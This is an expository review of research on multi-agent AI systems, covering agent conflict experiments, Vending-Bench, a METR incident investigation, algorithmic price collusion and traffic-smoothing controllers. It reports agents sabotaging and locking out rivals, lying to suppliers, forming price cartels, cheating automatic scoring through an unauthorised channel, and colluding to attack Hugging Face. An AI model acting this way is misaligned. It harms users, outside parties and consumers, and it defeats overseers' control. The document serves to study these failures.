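Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model received conflicting instructions to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour runs.

Every model tested soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents interfered with one another's programs and access to the machine, sometimes covertly. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

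- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all of them agreed on a resolution.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

The agents began fighting because they mistook conflicting orders for hostility. In many of the successful runs, they recognised the mistake, removed their hostile code, apologised and asked for a human to decide. But their interests still conflicted after they understood the situation, because each agent did best if the others gave way, as in the game of Chicken. Telling the agents about one another at the start would show how much of the sabotage came from the misunderstanding.

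Anthropic concludes that the willingness to settle is separate from other capabilities, because agents running the powerful Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and a more capable agent can use force sooner. But Mythos 5 also reached a truce in nearly every run, so the results show only that capability doesn't guarantee restraint, not that the two are unrelated. They also show that the final outcome is an incomplete measure, since a run that ends in a truce may include a period when one agent had already won by force.

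In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a contest between the different versions of the program, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour its own version, a small example of the proposer's advantage that Christoffersen and colleagues found with contracts. Settling the matter this way left some users worse off, because the losing agents gave up their users' instructions under an agreement that the agents had negotiated among themselves.

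### The flooded job queue

Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to a social dilemma. Agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that sent requests about 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Asking more often can help an agent get ahead of the others, but when all of them do it, the queue becomes nearly useless. This fits the definition of defection, although the agents may not have foreseen the result. Their similarity made the problem worse, because copies of one model in similar situations tend to choose the same tactic at the same time. Where one person in a group might make a mistake, all the agents make it. The agents also settled on the same strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where they all defected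 at the same moment, and they colluded in a pricing game.

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives. A limit on each agent's requests would be more dependable because it wouldn't rely on goodwill. The 117 accepted jobs come from a single striking run, so they don't show how often queues would fail this way.

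### Training a model to resist hostile agents

Agents that cooperate easily may also be easy to cheat. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a year to run a vending-machine business. The agent has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email. In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing businesses.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, had training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench 2, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

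| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2 | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Price cartels became less common but did not disappear after Anthropic removed the training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined them, though less than earlier models did. Andon Labs found no cases of the earlier deception or power-seeking. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it says that the lying, illegal cartels, threats and unpaid refunds in the Arena disappeared. Anthropic's explanation of the training's effects mentions dishonesty but not cartels.

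The link to this training is plausible, since Anthropic investigated it with access to its own training data. But it is hard for outsiders to measure, because the training covered business skills as well as resistance to hostile agents, and successive models usually differ in other ways too.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with the later Claude Fable 5. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to start price collusion. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 then set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces. Vending-Bench scores models by the money they make. In the computing task, Opus 5 never took over another agent's job, so its behaviour evidently depends a great deal on the setting.

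### Can an agent be both hard to cheat and honest?

Tit-for-tat is cooperative and hard to exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, but business offers many more ways to earn money. An agent can protect itself by checking a supplier's claims and refusing bad deals, but it can also gain by lying to an honest supplier. A reward based on profit would encourage both, so training on it could teach a model to cheat others as well as to protect itself.

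In the Arena, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and paying its customers' refunds, although it also took part in price cartels. The conflict between profit and honest dealing therefore seems to come more from what the training rewards than from the task itself. Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment is one attempt to change what training rewards, and it favours harming a partner only after bad results. Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models but tested it only in three small games.

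Trust raises a similar problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent used four sources to choose between routes, and one source sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. In a second test, groups of four agents had to make a decision. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, but each member also held a private fact. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

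An agent that became more suspicious of everyone would do better on the first test but worse on the second, because it would also dismiss a colleague with an important fact. Mythos 5 did well on both, so a model can learn to judge whom to believe instead of becoming more or less trusting of everyone. The second test involved no conflict of interest, so it is a clear example of a group failing without defection.

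### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents have the opposite fault and sacrifice their own task for the group. *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), a November news report by i24NEWS, described cases of this from a security incident in July. In the report, sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offered three possible explanations: the agents gave in to persuasion because their training had made them agreeable, they had absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training had rewarded shared success.

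METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each working on a separate cybersecurity test, had discovered an unauthorised way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others useful information.

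The report shows that many of these sacrifices were smaller than they sound. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little working time left. They also told some candidates that they had nothing to lose, because those candidates had already seen something that would disqualify them. One agent with a large remaining budget eventually agreed after reasoning that its chances of passing might already be close to zero. Another, which still expected to pass, cancelled its experiment minutes before finishing because the risk to its own task was too high.

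Most of the agents also wanted the same thing. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping the others or the group. Explicit trades of favours were rare, and the investigators didn't notice any free-riding, even though the theory of public goods predicts it among selfish agents. These observations come from one incident, and METR warns that its AI assistants may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

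Agents that were trying to help one another still failed to coordinate. They developed rules for pausing work and vetoing proposals, but one agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Another complained that someone had overwritten shared work despite its request to hold off.

The agents were colluding, since they cooperated at the expense of Hugging Face and the researchers running the tests. Better coordination among the agents would have been worse for people outside the group. One researcher told METR that some training had taught the agents to collaborate, which might explain their readiness to follow other agents' requests. Anderson reports that OpenAI also considers such training an important cause. Anderson argues that cooperative training can encourage collusion, while competitive training can encourage conflict and exploitation. The OpenAI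 agents fit the first claim and the vending-machine models fit the second, but neither case compared agents that differed only in their training.

### Which remedies from simpler settings these studies tested

This work uses very few of the remedies from small games and grid worlds. The experiments didn't use opponent shaping, payments between agents, enforceable contracts or reputation scores. Anthropic's training against adversarial agents is the closest thing to training with varied partners, but the details of that training are not public.

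The team lead resembles a central planner, but it gives instructions or advice rather than changing anyone's reward. It differs from a mediator because the users can't refuse it. The check that blocks an order until the agent has read its messages changes the rules, and it worked because whoever runs the ordering platform can impose it on everyone. The contest between Mythos 5 agents was a kind of contract, but no outsider enforced it and the losers could have gone back on their word.

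The computing task would be a good place to test payments. Each user could receive a share of the tokens, and agents could sell what they didn't need to users with more urgent jobs. This would give an agent a reason to release tokens and make takeovers easy to recognise as theft. Payments wouldn't help a sixteen-agent team in which most agents never act, because those agents wouldn't trade either.

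## Deployed systems: pricing algorithms and traffic control

For decades, companies have used algorithms to set prices, so pricing offers more evidence than any other field about learning agents in a real social dilemma. It also reverses the usual goal, because sellers that learn to cooperate with one another overcharge their customers.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026) that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

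### Competition as a prisoner's dilemma

Many laboratory studies use the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products that each cost 1 to make, and a standard formula determines how many of 100 potential customers buy from each. In the equilibrium of a single round, both charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, they would earn roughly the following profits per round.

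| | Seller 2 charges 1.92 | Seller 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.92 | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.47 | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

For the sellers, cooperating means charging the high price and defecting means charging the low one. When both switch from the low price to the high one, their combined profit rises by about 23. Customers lose about 39, because 21 of the original 94 stop buying and the rest pay more. The sellers' collective return therefore rises by half, but sellers and customers together are worse off.

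### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one considers a price cut. The most profitable cut is to about 1.66, which raises its profit for that round from 34 to 41. If its rival responds with one round at the competitive price, the seller then gives up about 11 in profit. A single round of punishment therefore deters the cut if the chance of another round is above roughly 0.65. Shops that change prices every day are almost certain to compete again, so even a short price war is a strong deterrent.

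In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs in the market described above can discover this scheme without being programmed to collude. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains that each program learned by trial and error to punish a price cut with a much larger cut of its own. Prices then rose again over several rounds.

This was more a proof of concept than a description of real shops. Fish and colleagues point out that such programs need long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit them.

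### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the first obstacle because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues ran a market for 300 rounds with two sellers, each using its own copy of GPT-4. Each agent received both sellers' past prices but only its own sales and profits. It could leave notes for itself, but it could not message its rival and was not told that the rival was a program.

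Fish and colleagues instructed all the agents to maximise long-run profit and ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. The first version also warned against actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, and profits came close to those of a monopolist under the first.

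When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first version whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the difference didn't come from what they knew.

When the two versions competed, the agent with the second version charged less and earned more. Its rival lowered its price somewhat but still charged more. The agents that cooperated best with others of the same version were therefore exploitable, although both sellers' prices stayed above the competitive price.

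The researchers investigated why prices stayed high by returning to earlier points in the recorded runs and replacing an agent's notes. Notes about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Each change is about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions. The agents' concern about price wars therefore affected what they charged.

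The agents punished price cuts only mildly. Under the first version of the instructions, a 10-cent price cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. The same estimates imply that if the first seller kept its price down, the second seller's price would eventually be about 2 cents lower. With such a weak response, undercutting would still be profitable at near-monopoly prices. Fish and colleagues interpret the pattern as reward and punishment, but the size of the response suggests that the agents overestimated the risk of a price war.

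A newer model behaved similarly. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and each seller earned 27.2 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. Collusion was imperfect, but customers still paid well above the competitive price.

Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents that all bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

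The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition. The price level would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

### What field data can establish about cause

*AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, lists two real-world studies among the research that supports concern about algorithmic collusion. The better known, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where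 two stations competed, margins rose only if both used the software.

This pattern counts against the harmless explanation that the software simply predicted demand better. Better prediction should also have helped a station with no competitors, or one whose competitor still set prices by hand. The results are more consistent with weaker competition.

It is harder to show that the software caused the change. Stations choose when to adopt it, and may do so when they already expect higher margins. The researchers reduced this problem by using adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station. This works only if those decisions affect local margins through the software alone, and the researchers can't fully confirm that from the data.

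It is even harder to tell from field data how the software raised margins. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, they may have been slow to test lower prices, or a shared supplier may have steered its customers towards similar prices. In a laboratory, researchers can force one program to cut its price and watch the other respond, but when they study petrol stations they see only the prices the stations chose.

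Broader data also can't separate collusion from other explanations. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. These firms might be colluding, but they might also be better at charging each customer what they will pay, or might have been growing more profitable anyway.

The laboratory experiments show that programs can reach high prices without an agreement, and the petrol-station data suggest that pricing software has weakened competition in at least one real market. Neither shows how often this happens across the economy.

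### Cooperation with whom, and at whose cost

Both kinds of remedy would also help sellers collude. Training that teaches agents to reciprocate would teach sellers to match each other's high prices and punish price cuts. An agent that cooperates robustly would be an ideal cartel member, because it could keep prices high even with unfamiliar sellers.

Incentive design has the same problem. A contract that fines a seller for lowering its price makes keeping the price high the better choice. A pricing service that sets prices for the sellers that delegate to it is a mediator in the sense used earlier. When competitors use such a service to keep prices up, lawyers call the arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion.

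The designer has to decide whose rewards these methods count. In the simulated market above, customers are represented only by a demand formula and have no reward, so a planner that maximised collective return would set the monopoly price. It would set a lower price if it also counted customers' losses, but the sellers own the pricing agents and have no reason to include those losses.

When algorithms set prices, consumers benefit from some of the failures of cooperation described in earlier sections. Independent learners' drift towards defection lowers prices, as does the difficulty of sustaining cooperation in large groups. The CMA cites research by Keppo and colleagues (2026), who found that more numerous and more diverse agents reduce the risk of collusion.

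### Harmless-looking algorithms can also raise prices

Rewording the instructions is the simplest safeguard, but the results are hard to predict. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future punishment less of a threat. Prices hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often as before. Asking the model whether it would help a seller collude is no more reliable. GPT-4 answered that it would not, but it kept prices high in the experiments.

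A regulator could instead ban algorithms that threaten competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that high prices can arise even without threats. In the paper's simplest market, production costs nothing, the cheaper seller makes the sale, and the customer will pay up to 1. Competition would push the price close to zero.

The first seller uses a no-regret learner, which over time does at least as well as any single fixed price would have done. The second seller then draws its prices at random from fixed odds and ignores everything its rival does, so it can't threaten anyone. It might proceed as follows:

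1. The second seller charges 1 in about 37% of rounds. In the rest it charges between 0.37 and 1, with lower prices more likely.
2. It sets the odds so that the learner would earn about 0.37 per round at any price in that range, with a slight advantage for the highest prices.
3. The learner settles just below 1. It makes the sale whenever the second seller charges 1, and the second seller makes it in all other rounds.
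4. Each seller averages about 0.37 per round, so the customer pays an average of about 0.74.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved weaker guarantees than this, but their numerical evidence also points to prices of at least 74% of the monopoly price.

The second seller is in effect a simple opponent shaper, because it charges a high price often enough to teach the learner to keep its own price high. If it always slightly undercut the learner, it would win every sale at first, but the learner would soon lower its price too. The two algorithms can be in equilibrium, meaning that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

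Quanta Magazine describes a stricter rule proposed by Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, which would allow only no-swap-regret algorithms. A seller using one of these could not have earned more by replacing one price with another in every round where it charged the first. Hartline and two graduate students showed that if both sellers use such algorithms, prices end up competitive. They also devised a way to test for this property without seeing an algorithm's code.

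The rule would catch the second seller in the example. The learner charges just below 1, so the second seller could have undercut it slightly in every round and earned almost 1. Its regret is therefore more than 0.6 per round. But the rule would also forbid prices that are merely badly chosen. Aaron Roth, one of Collina's co-authors, notes that being "kind of dumb" has not historically been illegal. Hartline argues that the example isn't collusion, because collusion has to involve both sides. He accepts that the rule wouldn't prevent every bad outcome when algorithms compete with people.

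Their disagreement is partly about what a regulator should try to prevent. Testing each seller's conduct may be enough to prevent collusion, but preventing high prices may require a regulator to act even when every seller's algorithm looks reasonable.

### What regulators are doing in 2026

Existing law deals best with people who agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to do it. The CMA treats such agreements as plainly illegal. It also warns that competitors can break the law by exchanging confidential information through a shared algorithm, even if they never speak to each other.

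Programs that learn on their own to keep prices high are harder to deal with. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that courts have read the main US competition law as requiring an express agreement. UK law prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses, but this prohibition may not cover two programs that only observe each other's prices. The CMA can, however, open a market investigation and may be able to remedy the problem without proving that the businesses had a common understanding. This power matters most for results like the one Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe.

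In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA puts much of the responsibility on businesses. It suggests that they audit the data behind their prices, test how a language model responds to different wording, and consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. The experiments by Fish and colleagues support testing more than instructions, because small changes in wording had unexpected effects. The CMA is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion and pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. Companies that break competition law can be fined up to 10% of annual turnover.

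US officials have also rejected ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He also said that a company can't claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology.

### A hundred cars on a Tennessee highway

In traffic, cooperation benefits almost everyone. When a driver on a crowded road brakes, the driver behind often brakes harder, and the slowdown grows as it travels backwards. The resulting stop-and-go waves waste fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap and brakes gently can absorb a wave, but most of the benefit goes to the cars behind it.

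In November 2022, researchers put 100 cars into live traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with an automated system controlling their speed but not their steering. According to *CIRCLES*, the project's final report, these cars made up roughly 2% or more of the traffic around them. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes the learned controllers.

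The researchers trained the controllers in a simulation in which one automated car followed a recorded drive and a line of simulated human drivers followed the automated car. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward for an earlier version, which set the car's acceleration directly:

r = −0.06 · E − 0.02 · a² − 0.6 · G − 0.005 · h/v.

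E is the average fuel use of the automated car and the 24 cars behind it, and a is the car's acceleration. G is 1 if the gap to the car in front is outside the permitted range, and 0 otherwise. The last term, the gap h divided by the car's speed v, discourages large gaps and applies only above a minimum gap and speed. The car's own fuel use is only one of the 25 values averaged in E, so this is a shared reward, like those discussed earlier for teams with one owner. Without the gap penalties, the car could save the most fuel by stopping.

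A safety layer could overrule the network. It calculated the time to a collision with the car ahead as if the automated car were going faster than it was, and braked hard if the result was six seconds or less. With both cars travelling at 30 metres per second, this kept them at least 30 metres apart. If the gap grew beyond 120 metres or six seconds of driving, whichever was longer, the layer made the automated car accelerate. The reward penalised the network whenever it triggered the layer, so that the network wouldn't learn to rely on the layer.

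On the highway, the researchers used a different version that adjusted the car's existing cruise control. Its reward also penalised departures from a target speed. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* explains that a central program, the Speed Planner, used live traffic data to set these targets and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. The cars didn't communicate with one another.

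Jang and colleagues tested this controller in simulation with automated cars making up 4% of traffic. The range in the first row comes from two versions of the Speed Planner.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel use | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | 17% to 23% lower | 2% lower |
| Bottleneck | 3% lower | 9% higher |
| Free-flowing | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The final controller combined two networks, one for low speeds and one for high speeds. In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network alone would have cut fuel use by at least 25%, but only by slowing traffic by more than 25%.

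*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars in the road test. This is close to the simulated result for a stop-and-go wave, which suggests that the simulation captured the main effect. However, the figure covers only traffic near the controlled cars, and traffic also changes from day to day for other reasons. Switching the controllers on and off at random times would give a more reliable estimate. The saving also comes from the whole system, including the Speed Planner, so it doesn't show how much the learned controllers contributed.

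A single project designed the system for every test car and set its goals, so the experiment didn't include owners with conflicting goals. The controllers also trained with simulated human drivers that followed a fixed formula, not with other learners that might learn to exploit them. Even ordinary drivers take some advantage of a cooperative car. When Lichtlé and colleagues allowed lane changes in their simulation, the simulated human drivers moved into the gaps left by the controlled cars, which let more cars through but left more of the traffic waves in place.

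Competing carmakers would have a stronger reason to defect. A carmaker whose controllers served only its own customers could rely on other companies' cars to keep the larger gaps and still benefit from the smoother traffic, much as agents in Cleanup eat apples while others clean the river.
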